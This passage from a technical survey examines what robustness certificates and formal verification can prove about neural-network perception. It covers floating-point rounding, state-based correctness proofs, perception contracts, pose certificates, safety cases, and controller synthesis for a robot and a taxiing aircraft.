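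The program's method can also overstate the certified radius even if the code has no bugs. It estimates a layer's Lipschitz constant, the most the layer can stretch a vector, by repeatedly applying the layer to a trial vector, and these estimates approach the true value from below. For a layer that multiplies one input by 3 and the other by 4, the constant is 4. Starting from the vector (1, 1), the first two estimates are 3.54 and 3.78. A certifier that stopped at 3.54 would report a radius 13% too large.

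The replacement by Tobler and colleagues uses a method whose estimates approach the true value from above. For the same layer it gives 5, then 4.28, then 4.05, so stopping early makes the radius smaller but still valid. They wrote the program in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier that checks code against a formal specification. Taking a few standard facts of linear algebra as axioms, the verifier proves that if the program certifies a list of scores at radius ε, every input that produces those scores keeps its label under any ℓ2 change of size up to ε.

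On an MNIST network trained for robustness, the verified program certified 95.74% of test images at a radius of 0.3, only 0.02 percentage points fewer than the original program. Because the verified program computes with exact fractions, it took 19 hours to calculate the Lipschitz bounds for a CIFAR-10 network, although certifying each image then took only about 8 milliseconds. Tobler and colleagues acknowledge one remaining gap, since their specification assumes that the network also computes in exact arithmetic.

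### Including the network's rounding in the proof

The proof does not always hold when the network runs in floating point. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, constructed counterexamples to the verified certifier this way. None appeared at the usual radii for networks with ordinary weights. After Murray deliberately changed the weights, the certifier issued false certificates at those radii for 24 to 370 test images per network.

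Murray's solution subtracts a bound on the rounding errors from the margin. Let m be the computed lead of the top label over another label at the centre, and L the Lipschitz constant of that lead. Let E₁ bound the rounding error in the lead at the centre, and E₂ the error anywhere in the ball. The certifier accepts the image if, for every other label,

m − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

The Lipschitz bound holds only for the exact network, so the proof needs two error terms. One accounts for the difference between the computed and exact leads at the centre, and the other accounts for that difference at the other image. The Lipschitz bound limits how much the exact lead changes between the two images. In the small ReLU network used earlier, the lead was 1.5 and L was about 11.05, which gave a radius of 0.136. If the two errors added up to 0.02, the radius would fall to 0.134.

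The table shows the share of test images certified for 32-bit networks. For the last column, an extra 64-bit run of the network tightens the error bounds.

| Test data | ℓ2 radius | Exact arithmetic assumed | Worst-case rounding | Rounding partly measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| EMNIST, 62 characters | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
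| EMNIST, 47 characters | 0.3 | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The CIFAR-10 network loses more than half its certificates under the worst-case bound on rounding error. The bound grows with the size of the input, and CIFAR-10 images are large compared with the certified radius. Network size doesn't explain the loss, since the 62-character network has the same architecture and loses about one point. A lost certificate means only that the bound was too loose to exclude an error. The certifier loses no certificates with 64-bit arithmetic and accepts nothing with 16-bit.

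The error bound holds for any order of additions within a layer's sums, which resolves the problem Szász and colleagues raised about order. It still requires a known number format and standard rounding. Murray avoided running the networks in TensorFlow, a common software library, because it replaces extremely small numbers with zero. The theory does not cover operations that merge several steps or routines written for particular chips. The proof assistant Rocq has checked the mathematics, but the certifier is unverified Python code. The code from Tobler and colleagues is verified, but for an idealised network that is less realistic than Murray's.

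### When two verifiers disagree

Most other verifiers do not account for rounding when the network runs. Murray counts α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT among those that assume exact arithmetic throughout. *SoundnessBench* (2024), a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples, also exposed bugs in both tools and in Marabou. In the main track of the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 wrong results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT and one for α,β-CROWN.

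The competition accepts a proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample as valid even if it violated the specification by a small tolerance, which effectively enlarged the ball. One tool could correctly prove robustness inside the stated ball while another submitted an image from just outside it, and both answers could count as correct.

Since 2026, the submitted image must lie inside the ball with no tolerance. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks, and compare the output with the specification:

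- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and overrules any tool that reported a proof.
- If it does so only when the organisers allow an error of up to 0.0001, the tool gets full points, but the counterexample doesn't overrule anyone.

The organisers introduced the second category because the reference run may compute a slightly different output for a mathematically valid counterexample near the boundary. They say that borderline cases remain, since the reference run also rounds. Specifying the software makes the verdict reproducible, but another implementation could still give a different one. In the longer term, they want to require each tool to produce a proof that others can check, which would reduce the need to trust the tool.

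### Before the image reaches the network

A certificate covers the array of numbers that enters the network, but a camera's output often goes through several steps first. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) describes a system that shrinks colour images from 224 × 224 pixels to 112 × 112 and converts them to greyscale, partly to make verification feasible. A proof about its network therefore concerns 12,544 grey values, not the 150,528 values of the original image.

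A short argument can sometimes extend a certificate from the preprocessed image to the original. If the program averages each block of four pixels and takes a weighted average of the three colours, changing every original value by at most ε changes each grey value by at most ε. An ℓ∞ certificate then holds for the original image at the same radius, apart from rounding. Other steps can enlarge changes. For example, a sharpening filter that doubles each pixel and subtracts the average of its neighbours can turn a change of ε into 3ε, so the certificate carries over to the original image at only a third of the radius.

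Compression is harder to handle because it rounds coarsely. If it rounds values to multiples of 10, then 14.9 becomes 10 and 15.1 becomes 20, so a difference of 0.2 becomes a difference of 10. A ball around the decompressed image may therefore exclude images that were almost identical before compression.

Developers can include such steps in the proof by writing them as extra layers. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023) does this for a simple compression method that merges similar colours, with proven bounds on the error. The lens, the sensor and the automatic exposure are physical, so a verifier can only include a model of them, and that model may be wrong in the same way as the fog formula in the steering experiment.

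### Which gaps matter most

Numerical gaps are a serious problem when a network comes from an untrusted supplier, who can choose weights that exploit a bug in the certifier or change the network's behaviour on a particular machine. The certificates may then be worthless. Developers who train their own network face a smaller risk, and they can reduce it further by keeping the software and hardware fixed, verifying the certifier's code and adding bounds for rounding and preprocessing. Some of these steps are demanding, and no tool yet does them all, but none requires knowing what an image shows.

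The same work cannot provide evidence about whether the classifications are correct. Murray's inequality would still hold if someone swapped two label names, and perfect arithmetic would not fix the mistakes the network has learned.

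## What would a proof of correct perception have to include?

A verifier can prove that a network's answers are right if someone can write down which answers are right. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) gives the example of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance network and the field's oldest benchmark. Its five inputs are measurements such as the distance and angle to another aircraft. Engineers could therefore require that the network never output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, and express that condition as ranges for the five inputs.

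No pixel of a camera image holds the distance to the car in front, so a similar requirement for a perception network has to start from the world. Let S be a set of states of the world, such as all the positions a car may have on a road. Let g(s) be the set of images that a camera could record in state s, and λ(s) the property of s that the network should report. The requirement is then

for all s in S and all x in g(s): f(x) = λ(s).

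If the property is a quantity such as a distance, the requirement becomes |f(x) − λ(s)| ≤ e for some tolerance e.

This adds the set of states S and the image model g to robustness. Together they replace the premises of a correct centre and label constancy. The right answer comes from the state, so nobody has to label images, and images that share an answer can be any distance apart in pixel values.

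A classifier with two label names swapped fails this requirement, and so does one that always answers "cat" if S contains anything other than cats. The classifier that relied on a tennis ball fails if S includes a cat with a tennis ball. But it can pass if every ball in S appears with a dog, so the proof establishes tracking only for the variation that S contains.

No classifier can meet this requirement when an image leaves the true label uncertain. The requirement must either exclude the states that produce such images or allow more than one answer for them.

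People usually avoid specifying S and g by using the training images. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that the inputs a network will receive in operation rarely have a precise mathematical definition, so people approximate them with small regions around the training inputs. With realistic radii, those regions can exclude even a second exposure of the same scene.

### Dividing a road into tiles

Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, carried out the first proof of this stronger kind. Their world is an idealised straight road with a centre line and two side lines, seen by a camera at a fixed height. Only the camera's sideways offset and viewing angle vary. A small convolutional network estimates both from a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels. The proof has four main steps:

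1. Divide the states into tiles. One tile might contain all offsets from 10.0 to 10.1 and all angles from 5.0 to 5.1 degrees. Its sides give the range of the true values.
2. Bound the images. Each pixel shows the point where a ray from the camera meets the road. As the camera moves within the tile, that point sweeps over a small area, and the darkest and brightest spots in the area give the pixel's range. The ranges of all pixels form a box that contains every image from the tile.
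3. Bound the outputs. A verifier computes the lowest and highest values that the network can output for any image in the box.
4. Compare. If the true value lies between l and u, and the output between l′ and u′, the error is at most the larger of u′ − l and u − l′.

If the network's estimate of the offset lies between 9.2 and 10.6 for the tile above, the error is at most 0.9, the larger of 10.6 − 10.0 = 0.6 and 10.1 − 9.2 = 0.9.

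The third step is ordinary robustness verification, because the box is an ℓ∞ ball with a different radius for each pixel. The result also proves correctness because the tiles cover every state and each tile comes with its true values.

Yang and Rinard used 960,000 tiles, each 0.1 length units by 0.1 degrees. One unit corresponds to roughly 5 centimetres. Solving four optimisation problems per tile took about 15 hours on 40 processors.

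| | Offset | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Range of states | 80 units (4 m) | 120° |
| Proved limit on the error | 12.66 units (63 cm) | 7.13° |
| Largest error found by sampling | 9.12 units (46 cm) | 4.08° |

The guarantee for the worst tile is weak, because it allows an error of 63 centimetres, a quarter of the width of a lane in this world. But for 99% of the states the proved limit is below 2.65 units, or 13 centimetres. Sampling found an actual error of 46 centimetres, so much of the worst-case figure comes from the network's mistakes rather than from loose bounds. A map of the limits over all tiles therefore also shows developers where the network needs improvement.

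Even a perfect network would get a limit equal to the width of a tile, because the method compares whole ranges. Smaller tiles give tighter limits but take longer to compute. The number of tiles also multiplies with each new state variable. If the camera's height could also take 100 values, the same computation would take about 62 days, and a fourth variable with 100 values would extend it to 17 years. Faster verifiers shorten the computation but don't change this growth.

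For a classifier, a tile passes only if all its states have the same true label and the score for that label stays highest throughout the box, so a tile that straddles a boundary between two true labels always fails. The method therefore reports where the true label changes, which a robustness certificate around a test image would miss.

### A generator in place of the camera

Tracing rays is easy when a scene consists of a road, lines and sky with fixed brightness. A real runway has skid marks and changing light, so Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, learned the image model from data. They used the kind of generator that other researchers have used to describe snow, but theirs also receives the state, so the true answer is available for every image it produces.

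The network under test steers a taxiing aircraft. It receives wing-camera images shrunk to 8 by 16 pixels and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. A fixed formula turns the two estimates into a steering angle. Katz and colleagues used 10,000 flight-simulator images to train a generator that turns a position, a heading and two extra numbers into such an image. The extra numbers account for variation that position and heading don't capture, such as how much of a centre-line dash is in view.

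Joining the generator to the steering network gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128. The team divided positions and headings into 16,384 cells and computed the range of steering angles possible in each. They then used the equations of motion to find which cells the aircraft could reach next. They proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error stays on the runway. If the initial heading error is below 10 degrees, the aircraft also gets close to the centre line within 16 seconds and remains there.

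The proof concerns the aircraft's path, so it allows errors in the estimates as long as the steering corrects them in time. It holds only for images that the generator can produce. To find out how much this leaves out, Katz and colleagues used the verifier to search for the closest generated image to each training image, with the state held fixed. The search showed that one candidate generator produced only views between the dashes of the centre line. A proof based on it would have omitted most views of the dashes, so the team used a different generator.

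In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) extended the method to larger networks. The earlier proof rounded the set of reachable positions up to whole cells after every time step, and the rounding errors accumulated. They joined several time steps into one large network and rounded less often. For the taxiing aircraft, the older method's final set of positions was 175% larger than theirs. For an emergency braking system with 24 times as many pixel values, the older method could not prove any state safe, while the new one made a useful analysis possible.

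A developer would like to prove that the network gives the right distance for every image of a car 5 metres ahead, but such images also depend on the car's appearance, the weather and everything else on the road. The paper's proof instead covers every such image that one particular generator can produce, and the paper states that this does not guarantee safety in the real world.

A benchmark in the 2026 verification competition tests a requirement of this type. As Ladner and colleagues describe it, a generator network receives a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings, and draws a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The property requires the estimate to stay within a range slightly wider than the range of distances supplied. The verifiers α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled 20 of the 21 instances, proving the property for eight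 and finding counterexamples for twelve.

Those twelve counterexamples are hard to interpret because the generator may have drawn the vehicle at the wrong distance, or the second network may have misjudged a correct picture. The second network is also the discriminator, which was trained to distinguish real pictures from generated ones while the generator was trained to produce pictures it would classify as real. Testing with an independent perception network would be more informative, but someone would still have to check that the generator draws the vehicle at 5 metres when it receives the number 5.

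### Asking only for what the controller needs

A perception contract specifies how accurate perception must be, working back from the system's safety requirement. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues developed the method in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (2023). *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines a contract as a map that assigns each state a set of permitted perception outputs. The network's outputs must lie in that set under the stated conditions, and the system must remain within a chosen set of safe states whichever permitted outputs perception gives.

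Suppose a car should stay within 2 metres of the centre of a wide lane. At each step it corrects half of its estimated offset y, and wind can push it sideways by up to 0.5 metres:

next offset = x − 0.5y + wind.

If y is within 1 metre of the true offset x, as the contract requires, the next offset is at most 0.5 · 2 + 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 = 2 metres from the centre. The car therefore always stays in its safe range, and the proof requires no images. A network that always reports zero is perfectly robust, but it breaks the contract whenever the car is more than 1 metre off centre.

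The difficult part is to show that the network satisfies the contract. In *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, Wang, Huang and colleagues split the error in the estimate into the change caused by a perturbation and the network's inaccuracy on the unaltered image. They bound the first by robustness analysis and assume that the second is zero, noting that bounding it is generally very challenging. In the lane example, a proof that perturbations shift the estimate by at most 0.3 metres would leave 0.7 metres for the inaccuracy on the unaltered image, but it wouldn't show that the inaccuracy is within that limit.

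Researchers usually address the second part with data. According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, earlier work built contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing, and used them to prove, for example, that a car stays in its lane. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) studies an aircraft landing on a runway and a drone flying through a series of gates. Its algorithm adjusts the contract using data and the safety requirement, and identifies the states and surroundings in which the system is safe. It also found conditions that may make the system unsafe, such as a low sun.

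In these cases the argument about the controller is a proof, but the evidence about the network comes from tests. If tests show that the network breaks its contract on at most 1 image in 10,000, a landing that uses 1,000 images could have up to a 10% chance of including a violation. A single violation would not necessarily cause an accident, but the proof does not cover a landing that includes one.

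Contracts also specify which outputs are permitted for each true state, but the system cannot observe the true state while operating. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) reverses this mapping by giving each estimate a bound on its error. A robot that estimates that an obstacle is 3 metres away, with an error of up to 0.5 metres, can then plan as if it were 2.5 metres away. Because the mapping is learned, the bound can be wrong, and the paper measures how well it holds under conditions absent from training.

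### Checking an answer against a known shape

For some tasks, a system can check whether an answer is right without verifying the network that produced it. One such task is estimating an object's pose, meaning its position and orientation. *Certifiable 3D Object Pose Estimation* (Talak, Peng and Carlone, 2022) estimates pose from a computer model of the object's shape and a cloud of points that a depth sensor has measured on the visible part of the object. An estimate is correct if it places the model within a stated tolerance ζ of the object's true pose.

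The system computes two certificates about the pose itself rather than its robustness. The certificate of observable correctness confirms that the estimate fits the data, meaning that the measured points lie where the model's surface should be when the model is in the estimated pose. For example, an estimate that turns a chair back to front fails this check.

If a mug's handle is hidden behind the mug, many rotations fit the visible points equally well, so a good fit is not enough to establish the pose. The certificate of non-degeneracy therefore confirms that the visible points determine the pose. *A Correct-and-Certify Approach to Self-Supervise Object Pose Estimators via Ensemble Self-Training* (2023) restates the result that both certificates together guarantee a pose close to the true one. In that paper, a pose counts as observably correct only if it passes both a three-dimensional and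 a two-dimensional check.

This comes closer to certifying correctness during use than any robustness certificate does, because it relies on a shape model instead of a label for the new input. The guarantee depends on the model matching the object and on the points belonging to that object. If a factory replaces a part with a slightly longer one, the old model may still fit well enough to pass the check.

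The guarantee can hold even if the network is unreliable, because the system rejects estimates that fail the check. Both papers also correct the network's estimates before checking them, and use those that pass as training labels for unannotated images. No similar check exists for "cat", because no shape model fits every cat and nothing else.

### Several outputs at once

Pose estimators often work from keypoints, which are landmarks such as the nose and wingtips of an aircraft. The pose depends on all the keypoints together, so a requirement on each one separately can be stricter than the task needs.

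Suppose a system measures an aircraft's apparent length from two keypoints and can tolerate a length error of up to 4 pixels. If d₁ and d₂ are the errors in the two positions along the aircraft, the task requires |d₁ − d₂| ≤ 4. Separate checks can ensure this by requiring each error to be at most 2 pixels. But if a change in the image moves both keypoints 3 pixels in the same direction, both checks fail even though the measured length is exactly right.

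Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, verify such joint requirements. For each keypoint, their networks produce a heatmap, a grid of scores whose highest value marks the estimated position. The verifier computes a set that contains every combination of heatmaps the network can produce for a range of altered images. It then searches this set for a combination whose highest values lie at positions that break the joint requirement. If there is none, the requirement holds. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the set may include heatmaps that the network never produces. Luo and Liu report high verification rates, including under strict error limits where checking each keypoint separately fails.

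The test images blend an original photograph, such as one of a parked aircraft, with altered versions of it. The requirement measures errors from the true keypoints in the original, which someone has to supply, and assumes that the alterations do not move them. So although a joint requirement describes acceptable outputs better, it still needs a set of states and an image model to cover photographs of other aircraft.

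### Human judgement as the standard

When nobody can write down the states, human judgement can set the standard. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) propose that a change to an image should not affect a vision system's decision if it does not affect a person's. One version of this requirement concerns correct answers and needs labelled images, while another concerns only whether the system keeps its answer, so it needs no labels.

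One study measured how much change people tolerate by collecting answers from about 2,000 participants on images altered in eight ways. It then tested 13 image classifiers against the resulting limits. This gives label constancy a measured radius, where the MNIST experiments had only an assumed one.

The limits describe what people in general can recognise, so they do not guarantee that the right answer stays the same for every image. The system's performance is also measured by tests on samples, which cannot rule out rare failures as a proof can. People are also sometimes wrong. If a driver cannot see a person in dark clothing at night, neither version requires the system to see that person, although a safe car might have to.

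### Does the image model only hide the problem?

One objection to state-based proofs is that they move the difficulty from verifying the network to building an accurate image model g. If g omits something that real cameras record, the car can crash even if the proof is valid.

In Yang and Rinard's model of the road scene, the sky has a brightness of exactly zero, so the box for every tile allows only zero in the upper half of the image. A real photograph lies outside all 960,000 boxes if even one sky pixel has a brightness of 1 out of 255.

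But because the model is explicit, this gap is easy to find and partly repair. Suppose a real image x from state s is close to an image x′ that the model produces for the same state. Then

|f(x) − λ(s)| ≤ |f(x) − f(x′)| + |f(x′) − λ(s)|.

A state-based proof limits the last term, and a robustness proof limits the one before it. A norm ball covers the small differences between modelled and real images, as with rotated photographs. In the road scene, widening each pixel's range by five brightness levels would cover over 99.9% of images with the camera noise assumed earlier, but it would also raise the limits on the error, perhaps by a lot.

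Whether real images are that close to modelled ones has to be measured. Katz and colleagues made a good start by computing these distances, but they used the images on which they had trained the generator. New images would give a fairer result. If all of them lay within the required distance, the rule of three would give an upper bound on how often other images from the same source lie outside it.

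The reply is weaker for conditions that nobody has recorded. Katz and colleagues took all their images from one 200-metre stretch of a simulated runway and left other weather and times of day to future work. Distances measured on those images can't be used to predict the effect of snow. If the perception network and the generator are trained on the same photographs, they are likely to have the same gaps, and the proof will then omit the images on which the network is most likely to fail.

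### From runways to pedestrians

State-based proofs are realistic where a few numbers describe everything that matters and someone controls what the objects look like. Runway markings follow published standards, and a factory has shape models of its own parts. Traffic signs have fixed designs, although dirt, damage and stickers add variation. Here engineers can list the states, build the image model from geometry, and measure how much real images differ from it.

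Estimating the distance to a car is harder because cars differ in shape and colour, but distance is still well defined. A developer could prove a limit on the estimation error for a set of known car models and test how well it holds for others.

For "pedestrian", both S and λ are difficult to write down. S would have to include people of every size and posture, in any clothing, pushing prams or half hidden behind vans, and no short list of numbers describes them all. To define λ, someone would have to decide unclear cases before attempting a proof, such as whether a person on a bicycle, a reflection in a shop window or a life-sized advertisement counts as a pedestrian.

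Negative cases are even harder to cover, because a detector must also report no pedestrian when none is present, so S has to include every street scene without one. A generator can produce many scenes with and without pedestrians, but nobody knows how to show that it can produce all of them. For such a category, developers can prove correctness only for a chosen set of scenes, such as those with an upright adult on an empty road at known distances, and must rely on tests for the rest.

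## What can certified perception contribute to a safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. Engineers write one for a whole system, such as a car, and break it down into claims that tests or proofs can support. A developer might offer certificates as evidence for the claim that a car reads stop signs correctly. That evidence is easy to overestimate because researchers often describe certificates in stronger terms than the proofs justify.

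### "Safe", "correct" and "verified"

*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) defines a network's decision as "safe" for an image and a region around it if a chosen family of changes, such as scratches or a different camera angle, never alters the output within the region. This is local robustness over a chosen region, so a decision counts as safe even if the network classifies a car as a frog throughout the region. Huang and colleagues explicitly assume label constancy, since the user has to supply a region in which every image has the same true class.

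They have a good reason for this narrow definition, since nobody can formally specify what an image classifier should output. But they motivate the work with self-driving cars and call for techniques that "can verify the correctness of their decisions". A reader who learns that a verifier has proved a driving network's decision safe will probably think the network identified the object correctly.

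Other terms can also suggest that a certified classification is correct. *Optimization and Abstraction* calls local robustness a "key correctness property". Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2022), in *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*, describe an input as "verified" when it passes a check such as a robustness certificate. They define passing as a sign that the network is likely to classify the input correctly, and they use labelled data to measure how likely. Without that measurement, "verified" would mean only that the output is stable.

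### What regulators and standards ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Accuracy is a separate requirement, and providers must state it in the instructions for use. The article covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity and requires providers to take measures against them where appropriate. It doesn't set a norm, a radius or a minimum certified accuracy. It doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own EU safety rules, but the Commission must take its requirements into account when it adds AI provisions to those rules.

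The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, and a certificate is the kind of evidence it covers. But the standard is a methodology, so the assessor still has to choose which property to prove and over which inputs.

Under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) 2024 guidance on machine learning, applicants have to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and justify how far test results carry over to new data. They also have to show that the trained model is stable and robust. A certificate can help with stability and robustness, but it can't replace the evidence about data and operating conditions.

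### Minimum requirement or security theatre?

Mangal and colleagues call robustness within norm balls a "minimal requirement for safe application of models in security-critical domains". Their argument is strongest when someone may tamper with the input. High accuracy on ordinary images then provides little assurance, because the attacker chooses the image. A network that fails when each pixel value changes by one level also fails against every attacker who can make larger changes. They do not expect bigger networks and more training data to solve the problem, since adversarial images are almost by design unlike the natural images in that data.

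But this is a minimum requirement only for claims about attackers who can alter pixel values. Where no such attacker exists, a system can be safe with a fragile classifier if its other parts tolerate the errors. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge the objection that norm balls are a poor model of real attackers, who needn't keep their changes small and seldom control every pixel. They also observe that companies deploy vulnerable models anyway and that few use certified defences.

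Cullen and colleagues fear that certificates "may provide more security theater than actual security". Their theorem states that a certificate can belong to a wrong label, but their main concern is how people will react to the word "guarantee". A company that believes its model is certifiably robust may see no need for other protection. Certificates can also help an attacker who sees them, because the radius gives a minimum distance to the nearest image with a different label. They therefore want certificates shown only to people with trusted access to the model.

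They also accept the objection that some protection is better than none, but they expect the false sense of security to outweigh the benefit. They support this prediction about people mainly by analogy with differential privacy, a way of adding noise to data to protect individuals, where others have warned that formal guarantees can turn into advertising. They don't present a study of how engineers or customers read certificates. Their remedy, stating the type of attack, the radius and the data, is easier to accept than their prediction because it takes a developer almost no effort.

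Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set a higher standard in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that a safety guarantee needs a world model (a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings), a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model. They reason that harm happens in the world, so a proof must refer to the world to rule it out. A robustness certificate comes from a verifier, but its specification covers only the network's outputs, and its world model is the single assumption that nothing changes the input by more than ε.

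The state-based proofs for the idealised road and the taxiing aircraft have all three parts, but nobody has a complete world model for a busy street.

### A robot that decides when to wait

Mangal and colleagues argue that robustness can also improve the safety of a whole system. They rely on two observations from a pair of earlier studies, both of which Mangal and coauthor Corina Păsăreanu worked on. More accurate perception led to stronger safety guarantees for the system, and networks tended to be more accurate on inputs where they were locally robust.

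In one of these studies, Calinescu and colleagues simulated a mobile robot that travels between waypoints and may meet another moving robot. At each waypoint, a small network predicts whether the two are on a collision course, and a controller decides whether to proceed or wait. The network takes as input the horizontal and vertical distance to the other robot and that robot's speed, angle and rate of turning, rather than an image.

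The controller also receives the result of up to two checks on each prediction. One is a certificate from the Lipschitz-based design GloRo, for an ℓ2 radius of 0.05. The other passes if the network's confidence, after calibration, is at least 0.8. The method has three stages:

1. Run the network and the checks on labelled test data, and count how often each true situation leads to each combination of prediction and check result.
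2. Put these frequencies into a Markov chain, a model that lists the possible situations and the probability of moving from one to another.
3. Try out many controllers, each with different probabilities of waiting, and use a program called a model checker to calculate the collision risk and journey time of each.

Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, the journal version of the work, give the counts for the confidence check:

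| True situation | "Clear", confident | "Clear", not confident | "Collision course" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a collision course | 180 | 353 | 5,088 | 5,621 |
| Clear | 25,095 | 8,571 | 9,713 | 43,379 |

Their model assumes that another robot is nearby 80% of the time and, if so, is on a collision course 25% of the time. With these rates, a "clear" answer is wrong 1.8% of the time if the network is confident and 9.6% of the time if it isn't. The controller can use this difference. In the model, an undisturbed trip to the next waypoint takes 9.95 seconds, each wait takes 5 seconds, and a collision adds 2.57 seconds. A short calculation then gives the following results:

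| Rule for the robot | Risk of collision per trip | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Never wait | 20% | 10.5 s |
| Proceed only on "clear" | 2.8% | 12.3 s |
| Proceed only on a confident "clear" | 1.2% | 14.0 s |
| Without the check, wait at random after some "clear" answers | 1.2% | 22.6 s |

The last two rules are equally safe, but the robot takes 8.6 seconds longer per trip without the check because it can't identify which "clear" answers to doubt. The exact values are less certain because the paper gives the size of the test set as 49,000 in one place and as a fifth of 20,000 in another.

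These figures are for confidence. To compare confidence with the certificate, Calinescu and colleagues calculated the best available trade-offs between safety and time for each set of checks, and measured how far these were, on average, from the trade-offs that perfect perception would allow. They did the same for a simulated system that uses data such as eye movement and heart rate to alert inattentive drivers, and has to balance risk against nuisance. Smaller distances are better, but the two columns have different units.

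| Checks available to the controller | Robot | Driver alerts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 300 |
| Confidence | 0.14 | 48 |
| Certificate | 0.13 | 78 |
| Both | 0.11 | 41 |

The certificate helped in both systems, which gives some support to the claim that it can make a system safer. But the confidence score alone did almost as well as the certificate for the robot and clearly better for the driver alerts. Adding the certificate to a controller that already had the confidence score brought only a modest further gain.

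The method works even if the certificate isn't a proof. Calinescu and colleagues prove that an additional check, however unreliable, can never make the best available controller worse. The controller can ignore a check that gives random answers, and if a check passes exactly the wrong predictions, the controller can act on the ones it fails. A certifier with a bug would also be acceptable, provided that the test data showed how often predictions were wrong for each answer it gave.

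The theorem assumes that the frequencies are known exactly. In practice, each additional check can double the number of groups into which the test data fall, so each frequency is estimated from fewer examples. Calinescu and colleagues also ran the robot controllers in simulation, and the results approached the predictions as journeys grew from 100 to 10,000 waypoints. This confirms the calculation, but the training and test data came from the same simulator, so it provides little evidence about how the controllers would perform in a real warehouse.

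### An aircraft that has to stay on the taxiway

The other study, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), does use camera images. It examines an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. The system's network, TaxiNet, estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and not turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

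They divided distance into five ranges and heading into three (left, straight and right), and counted TaxiNet's errors on 11,108 labelled images. The network classified 62.4% of distances and 70.0% of headings correctly. When the aircraft pointed right, the network classified its heading as left 10.7% of the time. They combined these rates with a simple controller and a simple model of the aircraft's motion in a Markov chain, and used a model checker to calculate the probability of breaking each limit.

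The same calculation can be done by hand for the first two steps. The aircraft starts on the line, pointing straight ahead. According to the published error rates, the network's estimates lead the controller to turn right by mistake with a probability of 26.6%. Once the aircraft points right, new estimates make it turn right again, past the heading limit, with a probability of 3.7%. The risk of exceeding the limit this way is therefore 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1%. A mistaken left turn adds little to this risk, because the network almost always recognises that the aircraft points left.

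Păsăreanu and colleagues then added a check that rejects suspicious images. It rejected 17.9% of the test images, and accuracy on the rest rose to 65.8% for distance and 76.0% for heading. The two-step risk fell to 0.237 × 0.018, or about 0.4%. This supports the observation that more accurate perception makes the system safer. The check, however, is a set of rules about which internal network values had accompanied errors on a separate set of 5,554 images, not a robustness certificate. The team couldn't use a standard robustness check because TaxiNet outputs numbers instead of classes, it uses an uncommon activation function, and they had no access to its training data.

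The result also depends on the assumption that the network's errors at one step are independent of its errors at the step before, given the aircraft's position and heading. But a shadow or a worn line can mislead the network several times in a row. In the extreme case where the network repeated its first estimates at the second step, every mistaken turn would lead to another in the same direction, and the two-step risk would be 39% instead of 1%. A real network's risk would fall between these figures, since the view changes when the aircraft turns, but the published error counts don't show where.

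The same applies to rejected images. After a rejection, the system takes another picture, and it gives up after ten rejections in a row. If each picture had an independent 17.9% chance of rejection, it would give up about once in 30 million attempts. But the rejections aren't independent, because a shadow that causes one is likely to cause the next nine too.

Both studies combine an exact calculation with measured rates and assumptions:

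| | Robot | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated exactly from the model | Collision risk and journey time | Risk of breaking the distance or heading limit |
| Measured on labelled data | Error rates for each check result | Error rates on 11,108 images |
| Assumed | The simulator resembles the real setting | Conditions stay the same, errors at different steps are independent, and the motion model is accurate |

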